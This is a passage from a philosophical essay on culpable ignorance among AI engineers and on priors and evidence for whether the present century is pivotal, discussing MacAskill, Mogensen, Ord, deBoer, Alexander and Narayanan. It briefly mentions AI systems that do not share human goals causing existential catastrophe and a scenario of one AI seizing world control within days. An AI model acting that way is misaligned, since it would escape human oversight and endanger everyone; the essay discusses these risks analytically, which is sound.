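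Sunstein's objection therefore weakens the rule about bad forecasts far more than it weakens the duty to know. If every option carries dangers, we have more reason to learn about them. Inquiry also carries risks. Patients may die while researchers run another trial, and a team that tests whether an AI system can design a deadly virus may end up with the design.

### The engineer who never asked

Jonas wrote that ignorance is no longer an alibi, but he didn't explain when a particular person is to blame for being ignorant. Philosophers who study culpable ignorance have worked on this question in detail.

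Suppose an engineer builds an AI system that finds faults in software so that the owners can repair them. She carefully measures how many faults it finds, but she never asks whether it could also exploit them. Her company releases it. A criminal uses it to shut down a hospital's computers, and several patients die. The engineer says, truthfully, that she had no idea it could do this.

Ignorance is often a good excuse. Alvarez and Littlejohn's *When Ignorance is No Excuse* gives the example of someone who puts sugar in a cup of tea without knowing that it contains arsenic. The poisoner is a murderer, but the person who served the tea has a perfectly good excuse. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Epistemic Condition for Moral Responsibility* describes the usual view that people are to blame for an act only if they know what they are doing and know that it matters morally, or are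 to blame for not knowing.

*In Defense of Moderation* (Goodrich 2023) describes a case closer to the engineer's. Anne, a lifeguard, pulls a drowning infant from a pool and gives it standard resuscitation. The infant dies, although the procedure designed for infants would have saved it. Anne had never heard of that procedure because she left her training ten minutes early for a cigarette, knowing that she might miss something important.

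Anne does her best at the poolside, so her mistake must have come earlier. In "Culpable Ignorance" (1983), the philosopher Holly Smith called such an earlier failure a "benighting act", because it leaves the person in the dark when she later does harm. It is harder to say what Anne is to blame for. Another trainee might have gone out for a cigarette with her and never had to rescue an infant. The two are equally guilty if Anne is to blame only for leaving the class, but if she is also to blame for the death, her guilt depends partly on bad luck. Either way, she was wrong to leave the class, and would have been even if nobody had drowned.

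The engineer's benighting act is less obvious than Anne's, because she may not have noticed she was missing anything. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy (2020) describes two views of such cases. Volitionists think people are to blame for their ignorance only if they were aware they had to inform themselves better. Attributionists think people are to blame whenever their ignorance comes from a lack of moral concern. The two views agree about some versions of the engineer's case but not others.

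| Why the engineer didn't know | To blame, for a volitionist? | To blame, for an attributionist? |
|---|---|---|
| She knew she ought to test for misuse but put the deadline first | Yes | Yes, if this showed too little concern for others |
| She cared so little about other people that the question never crossed her mind | No | Yes |
| She cared about safety, but the question never crossed her mind in her first week at work | No | No |
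| She tested for misuse and the tests missed it | No | No |

It seems wrong that the engineer in the second row should escape blame because she was too callous to think of the question. Volitionists can reply that she probably did know once. A lecturer may have told her to consider how people might misuse her work, and she may have decided to ignore the advice. Attributionists have a different problem, because people can't always tell indifference from ordinary forgetfulness, even in themselves.

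In practice, the two views differ less as warnings spread. An engineer who has read one serious article about the misuse of AI can no longer say that the question never occurred to her. Essays like Karnofsky's may therefore change what their readers are responsible for, even if those readers are unconvinced.

The engineer could be at fault in one more way. Guerrero (2007), in *Don't Know, Don't Kill*, rejects the thesis that people who act from ignorance are to blame only if they are to blame for the ignorance. He argues instead that people who know they don't know whether a creature has significant moral status shouldn't kill it without a very strong reason, even if their uncertainty is nobody's fault. He uses this principle to argue against killing and eating many animals.

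His principle is about moral status, but similar reasoning applies to uncertainty about facts. If the engineer did everything she could to find out whether her system could attack a hospital, and the tests were inconclusive, nobody can blame her for not knowing. But she is to blame for taking the risk if she releases the system anyway with no good reason to hurry. This makes Jonas's remark that ignorance is a reason for restraint more precise. It also shows that people can't fulfill their duty just by running tests and then doing whatever they had planned.

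### How much does anyone have to find out?

A duty to know can easily become too demanding. In "The Epistemic Duty to Seek More Evidence" (1998), the philosophers Richard Hall and Charles Johnson argued that people who aim to believe all and only what is true have a duty to seek more evidence about everything they aren't certain of. That would include the number of spoons in a neighbour's kitchen. Jonas's own wording is almost as demanding, since he thought a responsible person would have to consider the cumulative effects of technology on the whole planet. An engineer couldn't do this before every decision and still get work done.

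The duty to inquire is easier to limit if people have it because inquiry enables them to fulfil their other duties, as in some proposals the Routledge Encyclopedia mentions. An engineer must not recklessly endanger people, so she has to investigate how her system could endanger them. She doesn't have to predict its effect on house prices in 2090, because she can't find out and wouldn't know what to do with the answer.

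How much the engineer has to investigate also depends on how much harm the system could do and how easily she can check. A test that takes an afternoon is clearly worth running if the system might shut down hospitals. She can leave some questions to colleagues, but only if she has good reason to think they are asking them. If she assumes that the safety team has checked, while the safety team assumes that she has, nobody checks, even though everyone involved would say they take safety seriously.

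Some ignorance is innocent even under a strict version of the duty. The first chemists to make CFCs had no theory connecting refrigerators with the upper atmosphere, and a general instruction to think about the future wouldn't have given them one. A manufacturer who refused to read the research after 1974 was in a different position, because he had a specific warning about his own product and could easily have learned more by reading.

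## How likely is a pivotal time before any evidence is considered?

In 1974 a manufacturer of CFCs was warned about one particular gas, and he could check the warning. The civil servant's warning, that her century may be pivotal, is much vaguer, and a sceptic can object to it without knowing anything about AI. History contains many centuries, and most of them can't be the one that matters most, so the sceptic can ask why hers should be.

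The sceptic is talking about a prior, the probability someone gives a claim before considering the specific evidence for it. Karnofsky, in *Forecasting transformative AI* (2021), gives the example of a founder who says her start-up will be the next Google. There may be millions of start-ups, and hardly any end up like Google, so her claim starts with a very low probability. She has to explain what makes her company different, and a lower prior requires a better explanation.

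People have estimated the prior probability of living at a turning point at anywhere from one in a million trillion to about 30%. They disagree so widely mainly because they counted different things, and often because they were testing different claims.

### One person among a trillion trillion

MacAskill reaches the lowest figure using the self-sampling assumption, the rule that one should reason as if one were chosen at random from all the observers in some reference class. If the class contains n people, the prior probability of being among the m people who have the most of some quality is m/n. Scotland has about 5.4 million people, so a Scot with no idea how funny he is should put his chance of being one of the country's 100 funniest people at 100 in 5.4 million.

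MacAskill applies the same rule to influence. The Earth should stay habitable for about a billion years. Even with only a billion people per century, that makes 10,000 trillion people still to come. If our descendants also settled 0.1% of the Milky Way's 100 billion stars, and each star had as many inhabitants as the Earth, there would be a trillion trillion. The prior probability of being among the million most influential people is then

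1 million ÷ 1 trillion trillion = 1 in a million trillion.

This is roughly the chance of being dealt a royal flush three times in a row. If only a hundred trillion people are still to come, the figure is 1 in 100 million, which MacAskill compares to winning the lottery. He says the exact numbers don't matter for his argument as long as they are astronomical.

MacAskill asks readers to imagine a graph of how influential each moment in history is. If the value lock-in view is correct, the line is almost flat except for one spike at the present, a few decades wide in a history of many millions of years. He calls this an astonishing claim, and although he accepts that strong evidence can overcome even a tiny prior probability, he doubts that anyone has strong enough evidence for it.

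### If the future might be short

The argument takes a vast future for granted. Mogensen shows how much the answer changes when the size of the future is uncertain.

Suppose someone buys a raffle ticket without knowing whether the organiser has sold 10 tickets or a million, and thinks the two equally likely. The buyer's chance of winning is about 1 in 20, because there is a 50% chance that the ticket is one of only 10. Using the average number of tickets, about 500,000, would give a chance of 1 in 500,000. This is far too low, because the possibility of a million tickets greatly raises the average but barely affects the chance of winning.

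The same reasoning applies to the number of people still to live. Let N be that number in millions. If N were known to be n, the self-sampling assumption would give each person a 1/n chance of being among the million most influential. When N is unknown, we have to work out 1/n for each possible size, multiply it by the probability of that size, and add up the results:

prior = Σ (1/n) × P(N = n) = E(1/N).

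The prior is E(1/N), where E is the expectation, or probability-weighted average. It can be far larger than 1/E(N).

Mogensen's example is a 10% chance that the present 7.7 billion people are the last. In that case N is 7,700, and this possibility alone contributes

10% × 1/7,700 = 1 in 77,000.

The other 90% can only add to this. The result is about ten trillion times higher than MacAskill's one in a million trillion.

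MacAskill had come close to making this mistake himself. In an earlier version of the argument, *Are we living at the most influential time in history?* (MacAskill, 2019), he supposed that civilisation had a 0.01% chance of lasting a trillion years. That gives an expected future of at least a million centuries, and he concluded that the prior for any one of them was one in a million. In March 2020 he added a correction, explaining that the prior is 1/n if civilisation lasts n centuries, so the overall prior depends on how likely each length is.

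The 1 in 77,000 chance is so small because it is the chance that one particular person, out of 7.7 billion, is in the top million. In the same example, the chance that the present generation is more influential than any still to come is at least 10%, because if it is the last, no later generation can be more influential. Anyone who gives early extinction a substantial probability is therefore committed to a substantial probability that this is a decisive time.

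However, this helps with only part of the claim, because almost all of the 1 in 77,000 comes from the case in which humanity dies out. If we learned that our descendants would fill the galaxy, the figure would drop back to one in a million trillion. In his correction, MacAskill says he wants to discuss the case in which we are at the most influential time and also have an enormous future ahead of us. He thinks believers in a time of perils or in value lock-in have to give this combination a significant probability, since they think it is probably true if people act wisely.

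As Mogensen pointed out, Parfit's claim doesn't assume survival in this way. Mogensen considers repairing MacAskill's argument by weakening its hypothesis to the claim that the *expected* number of future people is astronomical. Someone who fears extinction can accept that, but the low prior no longer follows, because futures with few people now count as well. So the argument works against people who are confident both that humanity will flourish for billions of years and that our generation will have made the difference. It is much weaker against people who think we may be in serious danger.

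Comparing people today with those who lived before them doesn't restore the low figure either. At least 100 billion people have lived so far, so the prior probability of being among the million most influential of them is at most 1 in 100,000. But Mogensen points out that nobody can send money to the past, so this comparison hardly matters for deciding whether to spend now or save. MacAskill also believes that people today are more influential than anyone before them.

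### A low prior can also predict disaster

*Doomsday rings twice* (Mogensen 2019) shows that the improbability of our being important could support the conclusion that humanity will die out soon, and not only the conclusion that we aren't important.

Suppose that either 100 billion people will ever live, because humanity dies out soon, or 100 trillion will, because it survives. Suppose also that 10 billion people live during the time of perils, and that they are more important than everyone else in either case. A random person has a one in 10 chance of being among them if humanity dies out soon, but only a one in 10,000 chance if it survives. Because the first chance is a thousand times higher, someone who was 95% confident of survival should become about 98% confident of early extinction on learning that they are among the 10 billion.

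This argument is related to the Doomsday Argument, which reaches a similar conclusion from a person's place in the order of human births. Many philosophers answer the Doomsday Argument with the self-indication assumption, the rule that one's own existence makes it more likely that many observers exist. This raises the probability of a large population by exactly as much as the Doomsday Argument lowers it. Mogensen accepts that this reply defeats the older argument, but thinks it does not defeat his own. He holds that the correction has already been applied once one takes into account being "here now", so using it again to cancel the evidence from one's importance would count it twice.

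Mogensen also considers the possibility that the dangers are real but people can do almost nothing about them, just as a herd of triceratops could do nothing about an approaching asteroid. We would then be no more important than anyone else, and our position wouldn't be an unlikely one that needs explaining. He leans towards this answer but says he doesn't know.

The two conclusions have opposite effects on the case for vigilance. If extinction is likely and people can still reduce the risk, the civil servant has more reason to read her bills, but if she is as powerless as the triceratops, she has no reason to. She can't tell from the low prior alone which conclusion is right.

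### Years, people or inventions

The best-known popular version of the sceptic's argument, Freddie deBoer's *The Temporal Copernican Principle* (2024), is based on counting years. deBoer was responding to the historian Yuval Noah Harari's prediction that AI would soon transform humanity. In cosmology, the Copernican principle holds that humans don't occupy a privileged position in the universe. deBoer wanted commentators to assume the same about their position in history.

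DeBoer supposed that our species is about 250,000 years old and will last another 50,000, and that Harari will live to 100. He then asked how likely it was that Harari's life would overlap with the most important period in those 300,000 years. He put the chance at 0.33%, but 100 years out of 300,000 is 0.033%, or one in 3,000. The correct figure is a tenth of his, which strengthens his argument. He added that people naturally overrate their own times, but that is a claim about psychology and needs separate treatment.

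In *Contra DeBoer On Temporal Copernicanism* (2024), Scott Alexander corrected deBoer's arithmetic and then rejected his method. He wrote that humanity probably came closest to destroying itself in 1983, during deBoer's own lifetime, because of a Soviet false alarm about a nuclear attack. New weapons capable of ending civilisation were clearly more likely to appear in the 20th century than between 184,500 and 184,400 BC, even though both periods are 100 years long.

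Alexander's explanation is that different kinds of event are spread over different things:

| What the events are spread over | Example | Share falling in one present-day lifetime |
|---|---|---|
| Years | The largest asteroid strike in human history | 0.033% |
| People | The greatest playwright who has ever lived | About 7% |
| Technical and economic advance | The most important invention so far | About 15% |

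The 7% is the share of all humans ever born who are alive today, a figure deBoer had mentioned himself. The 15% is much rougher. Alexander preferred to measure growth in proportion to what came before. This gave about 20% for output and about 15% for productivity, which he estimated by eye from a graph. In absolute terms, two thirds of all growth has happened since deBoer's birth, because world output rose from about $40 trillion to $120 trillion a year during his life. But this measure makes a tractor that raises a harvest from 10,000 bushels to 10,100 look more important than the invention of farming, which might have raised it from 10 to 100.

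He then asked about a technological change as large as agriculture or industry, which is close to what Karnofsky means by transformative AI. There have been two such changes, so he doubled the 15% to get a prior of roughly 30% for another within a lifetime.

Alexander's way of counting is better for this kind of event, since inventions depend on earlier inventions and on people to make them. But his 30% assumes that the next lifetime will contain about as large a share of all progress as the last one did. deBoer's *To Learn to Live in a Mundane Universe* attacks this assumption, drawing on the economist Robert Gordon's argument that American life changed far more between 1870 and 1970 than it has since. An American taken from 1910 to 1960 would find flush toilets, refrigerators, cars and antibiotics almost everywhere, while one taken from 1960 to 2010 would find better versions of things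 he already knew. Infant mortality fell from about 15% to 2.6% over the first of these 50-year periods, and to 0.6% over the second.

If progress has slowed, the prior should be lower. But if the coming lifetime contains only half the share of progress that Alexander assumed, his 30% becomes 15%, which is still about 450 times deBoer's corrected figure. Slow progress in recent decades also can't show that progress will stay slow, and we need evidence to tell whether AI is now speeding it up.

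deBoer also objected that Alexander's reasoning would have given people in the 1810s, 1860s or 1910s equally good grounds for calling their own age extraordinary. They did have good grounds, and by deBoer's own account many of them were right. Someone who had told an audience in 1910 that the next fifty years would transform daily life would have been making an accurate forecast, and the temporal Copernican principle would have advised the audience to ignore it.

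Alexander was less sure how to treat an apocalypse. If the world ended tomorrow, 7% of all humans would have been alive to see it, so nobody should dismiss the idea as absurdly unlikely. But the end could also be millions of years away, after trillions more people have lived, and he admitted he didn't know how to turn the 7% into an overall probability. He counts only up to the present, whereas MacAskill includes everyone still to come. The biggest invention so far may look minor in a million years, so even if the 15% is correct, we can infer little from it about whether ours is the most influential time of all.

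### How much does it matter that we are early?

Karnofsky tried to estimate a prior that takes the long future into account, starting with the sceptic's version. Humans have existed for between 500 and 50,000 centuries, depending on who counts as human. If the future is as long as the past, any one century has between a 1 in 1,000 and a 1 in 100,000 chance of being the most important. If civilisation lasts for billions of years, the chance is below 1 in 10 million.

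Karnofsky thought these figures left out what we already know about how early we live. If humanity has billions of years ahead of it, people alive now are among the very earliest, and whatever sets the course of a galaxy-wide civilisation probably has to happen near its beginning. People went from the first civilisations to computers and space probes in about 10,000 years. He found it reasonable to give a 10% chance that they will launch a stable galaxy-wide civilisation within the next 10,000 years. Spread evenly over those 100 centuries, this is 0.1% per century, or 1 in 1,000.

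That was still far below Karnofsky's own estimates. He said the gap was about a hundredfold, but the 15–30% he was defending makes it 150- to 300-fold. He accepted that he had to close it with evidence about AI. The 10% is also a judgement he doesn't derive from anything, and someone who thinks star travel is impossible, as deBoer does, would put it near zero.

Toby Ord, a philosopher who has written a book on existential risk, argued in the comments on MacAskill's 2019 post that early centuries deserve a higher probability of being pivotal than late ones, because some events can happen only once. If humanity dies out or locks in its values in one century, it can't do so in a later one.

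Ord used Laplace's law of succession to estimate the chance of a first decisive event this century. Under this rule, if something has not happened in n periods, and nothing else is known about how likely it is, the chance that it happens in the next period is 1/(n + 2). *Homo sapiens* has existed for about 2,000 centuries, so the chance is about 1 in 2,000. Ord preferred a different assumption about the unknown rate, which gives 1 in 4,000.

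Ord then counted lives instead of centuries, because more people means more chances for something to happen. He estimated that about a twentieth of everyone who has ever lived is alive now, which raises his two figures to 5% and 2.5%.

MacAskill had several objections:

- The rule goes wrong for other superlatives. The first person ever to live would have to think there was a 50% chance that nobody stronger would ever be born, even if she knew that billions of people were coming.
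- The answer depends on when the count starts. It could begin with the first computers, the first cities or the first mammals.
- The probabilities don't add up to 1. If only three people will ever live, the rule gives them a combined chance of 3/4 of being the most influential, although one of them must be.
- The rule gives the same probability to a lock-in of fascist values, of Kantian values and of any others one can name. Together, these would make some kind of lock-in almost certain.

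Ord answered that he would use the rule for extinction or lock-in, where an early event rules out later ones, but not for strength, where an early champion doesn't prevent a later one. For extinction or lock-in, the missing quarter in the three-person example is the chance that the event never happens, not a mistake. The starting date matters less when one counts people, because early populations were small. Ord agreed that the rule needs adjusting when many hypotheses overlap.

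Ord's most damaging admission was that, if the rule were a good guide, the decisive event should almost certainly have happened already. Counting in centuries, the rule gives only a 1 in 2,001 chance of getting this far without it. MacAskill suggested that such a long wait should make us think the rate is very low, and Ord conceded that this might reduce or remove the advantage of his own prior. The 5% therefore looks too high for a neutral starting point.

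Ord's weaker claim, that early times deserve more weight than late ones, is easier to defend. MacAskill was sympathetic to it and objected mainly to how steeply Ord's numbers fell. Another commenter averaged over several simple patterns and, assuming a long future, estimated a 2% chance that the most influential moment will fall in the next ten centuries, or about 1 in 500 per century, close to Karnofsky's figure.

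The same kind of rule works better for AI itself, because there is a natural starting date. The 8% and 20% forecasts mentioned earlier came from this rule and assume that attempts to build transformative AI began in 1956. Depending on the assumptions, the probability of success by 2100 ranges from 5% to 35%. If one counts research and computing power instead of years, moving the start back 10,000 years changes the result less than one might expect, because so much of the research and computing will happen in the coming decades.

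### The leverage penalty

MacAskill's rule resembles a proposed defence against Pascal's mugger, who could justify any demand by promising a larger reward. In *Pascal's Muggle* (2013), Eliezer Yudkowsky discusses a "leverage penalty", which lowers the probability of a claim in proportion to the number of people it would allow someone to affect. The economist Robin Hanson's reason for the penalty is that if the fate of a trillion people depends on one person, only one in a trillion can be that person. If the mugger multiplies the number of people at stake by a thousand, the victim divides the probability by a thousand, so the larger promise gives the victim no more reason to comply.

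Yudkowsky found the penalty hard to avoid, but saw that it could make people impossible to persuade. In his story, the mugger promises to save a googolplex of lives (a 1 followed by 10¹⁰⁰ zeros) and proves his powers by tearing open the sky. The victim still refuses, because no evidence a human brain could take in would overcome a prior of one in a googolplex. A few days later, a colleague shows him simple equations that explain dark energy and fit all the data. He rejects these too, because they imply that humanity could have a googolplex of descendants.

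The numbers are less extreme for the universe as astronomers describe it. Yudkowsky supposes that the reachable galaxies could support about 10⁸⁰ centuries of life, and that their fate depends on the 100 billion or so humans who have lived so far. He puts the prior probability of being one of those humans at around 10⁻⁶⁸. Any particular sequence of 226 coin tosses is about as unlikely, yet someone who tosses a coin that many times readily believes the sequence she gets.

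He thinks that belonging to this early group is just as easy to confirm. The civil servant can look around her office and see that she is a human being on Earth, and hardly anyone in a galaxy-wide future would have the same experience. Her observation overcomes most of the improbability. If she also claims to be among the 10,000 people who do most to save the future, she has to overcome only a further factor of 10 million.

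She can tell from looking around the office that she is early, if humanity has a long future, but not that early people decide what happens to everyone else. Another reader of MacAskill's post thought that a person who seems extremely early and extremely powerful should consider three explanations: she is very lucky, she isn't early, or early people have less influence than they think. She would not be early if the future is short, or if she is living in a simulation of the past. Yudkowsky accepts that many such simulations would dilute her influence. His argument therefore answers the sceptic who says that nobody could occupy such a special position, but the claim that people in this position have enormous power still needs separate support.

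He also warns against choosing a reference class that nobody can argue their way out of. Suppose the civil servant counts herself among all the people who have wrongly believed that their work was vital to the world. Whenever she finds a good argument that her case is different, she can dismiss it as the kind of thing deluded people find convincing. Karnofsky similarly distrusts any way of thinking that would reliably persuade people that they don't live in the most important century, because some people presumably will. A defender of low priors could reply that a rule which misleads one century in a million is an excellent rule, although that century is also where the mistake would do the most harm.

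### What the choice of reference class can settle

The figures are hard to compare directly because they belong to different claims:

| Source | Claim | Prior | Assumes a long future? |
|---|---|---|---|
| MacAskill | I am among the million most influential of a trillion trillion people | 1 in a million trillion | Yes |
| Mogensen | I am among the million most influential people still to come | At least 1 in 77,000 | No |
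| Karnofsky | This century launches a stable galaxy-wide civilisation | 1 in 1,000 | Yes |
| Ord | The first extinction or lock-in event happens this century | 2.5% to 5% | No |
| Alexander | A change as big as agriculture or industry happens in my lifetime | About 30% | No |

A person can consistently accept both the highest and the lowest figure. She may think there is a 30% chance that technology will transform life before she dies and almost no chance that she is among the million most influential people in the history of the galaxy.

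No general rule determines which reference class is correct. Bostrom, who named the self-sampling assumption, thinks arguments based on it are trustworthy only when they hold up under many different choices of class. Mogensen answers that all reasoning from frequencies has this problem. An insurer must choose whether to group a driver by age, town or type of car, and still manages to set a price. But the insurer can check that choice against thousands of later accidents, and nobody has a record of past civilisations against which to check the choice of class here.

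The counting argument is strongest against superlative claims. Only one century can be "the most influential", so the prior for any given century must fall as the number of centuries grows. But more than one century can be pivotal, and if one in ten has unusually large and lasting effects, the prior for any given century is 10% however many centuries there are. MacAskill himself lists past periods that may have been especially influential, including the founding of the great religions, the writing of the American constitution and the Cold War. A reader who disagreed with deBoer thought that history was "all turning points", which would make it quite likely that a given century is pivotal, but also less remarkable.

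MacAskill objects that weakening the claim doesn't help much, because being in one of the ten most influential times is only ten times as likely as being in the most influential one. His objection holds if the ten are chosen from millions of centuries. But he also considers a comparison with only the next thousand years, because people may not be able to pass resources on any further than that. He still thinks it unlikely that we in particular can do the most good. If we compare centuries instead of individuals, however, each of the next ten starts with a one in ten chance of being the most influential.

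Nobody can find out what will happen just by counting. Bostrom imagines a philosopher who tells physicists to cancel an experiment, arguing that one of their two theories must be true because it implies a trillion times as many observers. Ord thought MacAskill's method came close to the same mistake, since it seems to rule out extinction or permanent lock-in in the next century without any investigation of weapons, diseases or AI.

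The choice of class determines how much evidence the civil servant needs. If she starts at one in ten, she needs no more, because that is already the probability used in her calculation. If she starts at 1 in 1,000, she needs evidence about 100 times more likely if her century is pivotal than if it isn't. If she starts at one in a million trillion, the evidence has to be about 100,000 trillion times more likely, and no amount of reading about AI could plausibly provide that.

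## How strong is the evidence that this period is pivotal?

Before the civil servant weighs the evidence about AI, she has to decide how far to trust her own reading of it. MacAskill argues that she has reason to distrust that reading because it is leading her to conclude that this period is pivotal.

### A conclusion that casts doubt on the reasoning

Like any exact sequence in a long run of coin tosses, any exact order of a shuffled pack of cards is extremely unlikely, yet nobody who sees a jumbled order doubts it. A shuffle is just as unlikely to put the cards in perfect order, from the two to the ace in each suit, but in that case there is a better explanation: nobody shuffled the pack.

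MacAskill calls the claim that we live at the hinge of history "fishy" because it is very unlikely and there is another plausible explanation for why it seems true. Someone who concludes that she lives at the hinge may have made a mistake, and people make mistakes far more often than they live at a hinge.

MacAskill gives several reasons to expect mistakes in judging whether the present is pivotal. Present events are easier to see than past or future ones. People who want the world to do more to prevent extinction, including MacAskill, would be glad if others thought the risk was high. And nobody has a good record of predicting which events will matter in the long run. One of his examples is Li Si, who urged the ruler of Qin to conquer the rival Chinese states because this was "the one moment in ten thousand ages". The example is awkward because Li Si was probably right that the moment was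 pivotal, even though he had no basis for comparing it with ten thousand ages. Qin did conquer its rivals, and in 221 BC it unified China under an emperor.

A Bayes factor measures how strongly a piece of evidence supports a claim. It is the probability of seeing the evidence if the claim is true, divided by the probability of seeing it if the claim is false. To update a belief, we multiply:

odds after the evidence = Bayes factor × odds before the evidence.

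For example, suppose a disease affects one person in 1,000, and a test comes back positive for 90% of people who have it and 9% of people who don't. A positive result has a Bayes factor of 10, so it raises the odds of having the disease from 1:999 to 10:999. That is still a probability of only about 1%, so nearly all positive results are false alarms. MacAskill thinks the evidence for living at the hinge is almost certainly a false alarm too.

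His calculation starts from a prior of 1 in 100 million. Raising that to 1 in 10 takes a Bayes factor of about 11 million, which he rounds to 10 million. A randomised trial that barely reaches the usual standard of statistical significance has a Bayes factor of around 3, and a factor of 100 counts as "decisive" on one traditional scale. The arguments about AI and extinction were informal and mostly concerned future events, so in 2020 he saw little reason to give them more weight than one good trial.

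Bayes factors multiply when pieces of evidence are independent, so 15 independent trials with a factor of 3 each would give a combined factor of more than 11 million. But the arguments for a pivotal period are not independent, because most of them share assumptions about what AI will be able to do. If those assumptions are wrong, many of the arguments fail together.

Fishiness also limits the size of the factor. Suppose one in 100 careful people who don't live at a turning point would conclude that they do. Then the civil servant is at most 100 times more likely to reach this conclusion if it is true than if it is false, however convincing she finds the arguments. The table shows the highest probability she could reasonably reach.

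| Prior | If 1 in 10 would reach the conclusion by mistake | If 1 in 100 would |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 million | 1 in 10 million | 1 in 1 million |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1% | 9% |
| 1 in 10 | 53% | 92% |

The argument is therefore very strong against anyone who claims to be among the million most influential people in a vast future. It is much weaker against the claim that this is one of several pivotal centuries, because that claim has a higher prior probability. The civil servant can also justify more confidence than the table shows if she finds evidence that doesn't depend on her own judgement of what is important.

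### What sets these centuries apart

Economic growth is evidence that this period is unusual. MacAskill puts the growth of the world economy at around 3.5% a year and shows that growth near this rate can't last. Even at 2% a year, in 10,000 years the economy would produce 10¹⁹ times today's world output for every atom in the galaxy. If humanity has a long future, fast growth can fill only a small part of it, and we live in that part.

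Rapid economic growth matters here because it comes largely from new technology. If the future depends on how people handle a few inventions, such as advanced AI or a new kind of weapon, a period of rapid invention is more likely to include one of them. MacAskill considers this the strongest argument that we live at an unusually influential time. He adds that rapid change makes it harder to carry out long-term plans, which reduces the influence of people who care about the distant future.

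We are also unusual in living on a single planet. One disaster could reach everybody, and a given sum of money is a larger share of all resources than it would be in a civilisation spread over many worlds. A person can send a message to almost anyone alive instantly, whereas a message to the nearest star would take four years. MacAskill thinks these facts should considerably raise our estimate of the chance that this period is pivotal.

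He is less convinced that settling other planets would make humanity safe. It would protect people from asteroids, but astronomers have already found all the near-Earth asteroids more than 10 kilometres across. Ord estimates the risk of an existential catastrophe this century at about one in six, and he attributes almost two thirds of that to AI systems that are more intelligent than humans and don't share their goals. A system able to kill everyone on Earth could probably reach Mars as well.

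Neither fact singles out the present decade. MacAskill supposes a 10% chance that the most influential time falls in a period of unusually fast growth, and that such a period could last up to 10,000 years. If that chance is spread evenly over 10,000 years, each century has a 1 in 1,000 chance, the figure Karnofsky reached by a different route, and each decade has a 1 in 10,000 chance.

If fast growth ends sooner, the same 10% is spread over fewer centuries. MacAskill cites evidence that growth is already slowing in the most advanced economies and that falling birth rates could stop it by 2100. If the whole period of fast growth lasts only 500 years, each of its five centuries gets 2%. But a slowdown makes it less likely that anyone will invent the decisive technology in that time, so the 10% should fall.

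Karnofsky wrote that someone who expects humanity to take 100,000 years to settle the galaxy holds much the same view as he does "in the scheme of things". One critic of his series rightly objected that a claim about this century can't treat a hundred years and a hundred thousand years as the same. Karnofsky's remark supports the view that humanity is at an early stage, but the civil servant needs evidence about AI to judge whether this year's laws are unusually important.

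### What recent AI progress adds

The evidence about AI is much better than it was when MacAskill wrote his paper, and in 2025 he said that progress in AI had changed his view. Alexander (2026) reports in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that AI forecasters now equal or beat the best humans on standard forecasting questions, such as who will win an election. The best of these systems are specialised, but general models like ChatGPT and Claude are only about six months behind. AI also writes most of the code at the leading AI companies and does a growing share of their research. deBoer's 2024 picture of AI as a weak, oversold technology is out of date.

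A period can have powerful AI without being pivotal. People who think AI will change life gradually, as electricity did, may also have expected the systems of 2026 to be very capable. Suppose the civil servant would have given such systems a 60% chance of existing by now if her century is pivotal and a 20% chance if it isn't. These invented numbers give a Bayes factor of 3, which would raise a 10% probability that the century is pivotal to 25%, and a probability of 1 in 1,000 to only about 1 in 330.

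AI that helps with AI research is more direct evidence, because Karnofsky's argument depends on a loop in which AI systems produce the ideas that lead to better AI systems. The loop is incomplete if people have to do part of the work. If AI did half the work on a project instantly and people did the rest at their old speed, the project would take half as long. If AI did 90%, it would take a tenth as long. That would fit a decade of research into a year, but the acceleration would still have a limit until AI could do every step.

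A new ability also takes time to have an effect outside the laboratory. One software team leader says that work that used to take a week now takes an hour-long planning meeting and two hours of computing under an engineer's supervision. An employee of a state agency says that nothing has changed there in 18 months, and that the agency may soon go backwards because it can't keep its software up to date. Both descriptions could easily be accurate, even though both employers can buy the same AI systems.

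Alexander estimates this delay in *My AI Opinions*, a June 2026 post. He defines it as the time from the arrival of AI that could do 90% of knowledge-work jobs until AI actually does half of that work. Personal computers took about 20 years to spread through the workplace, but AI has been spreading faster, and he settles on a rough median of 10 years. The delay could be shorter because sufficiently capable AI could do much of the installation itself, including the work of IT departments and security experts.

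Alexander gives a 25% chance that AI able to do 90% of these jobs will exist by 2027, and a 25% chance that it will take less than three years to go from there to AI doing half of all knowledge work. If the two are independent, there is about a 6% chance that both will happen, which would mean AI doing half of all knowledge work by around 2030. Someone can therefore expect highly capable systems very soon without expecting them to change most office work by the end of the decade.

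deBoer's better argument is about this delay. In an interview summarised in TBPN's *Writer Fredrik deBoer bets against AI economic apocalypse* (2026), he pointed out that the internet and the smartphone reshaped culture but left American productivity growth about where it was in the mid-1990s. He also recalled that in 1998 a distinguished geneticist told pupils at his school that, thanks to the sequencing of the human genome, nobody would be working as a doctor a decade later. Productivity did grow by 2.7% in 2025, nearly twice the 1.4% average of the past decade. deBoer was cautious about that figure, and one good year is too little to show whether he is wrong.

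### If institutions set the pace

The researchers Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor have developed the most careful version of the view that AI will change society slowly. They call AI a "normal technology", though in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025) they add that "normal" doesn't mean mundane or predictable. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, published in November 2026, they and Rishi Bommasani describe AI as transformative and expect its abilities to keep improving quickly. But they argue that changes in people and organisations will set the pace of AI's effects more than its abilities will.

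Suppose a company releases a system that diagnoses illness better than any doctor. Regulators have to approve it, hospitals have to connect it to their records, insurers have to decide who pays when it makes a mistake, and doctors have to learn when to overrule it. Any of these steps could take years, and a more capable system wouldn't necessarily make them much faster. The delay would give people time to notice problems and correct them, so no single month or year would decide everything.

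If this is right, it is a serious objection to the scenario in which one AI system gains control of the world within days or weeks, but a much weaker objection to the idea that the period is pivotal. Factories also spread over generations, and people still live with many of the laws and institutions that grew up around them. If institutions determine how fast the technology spreads, the people who design them, including the civil servant, have more influence over the result.

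Institutions also slow some uses of AI less than others. A criminal who uses AI to design a virus doesn't wait for a regulator's approval, and an AI company can use its newest system in its own research before any outside customer adopts it. Institutional delays may therefore hold back many of AI's benefits more reliably than its misuse or improvement.

In *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) accepts part of this. He says the normal-technology view holds unless there is a discontinuity, for example through recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better versions of themselves. He takes that possibility seriously but argues that no laboratory milestone will suddenly put everyone out of work. His argument is persuasive about jobs, because employers would still need time to reorganise. It is less reassuring about security, because a system could become dangerous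 long before most employers had found a use for it.

Both sides expect AI to transform society. They disagree mainly about how much AI can speed up its own development, and how much people could still correct if it did.

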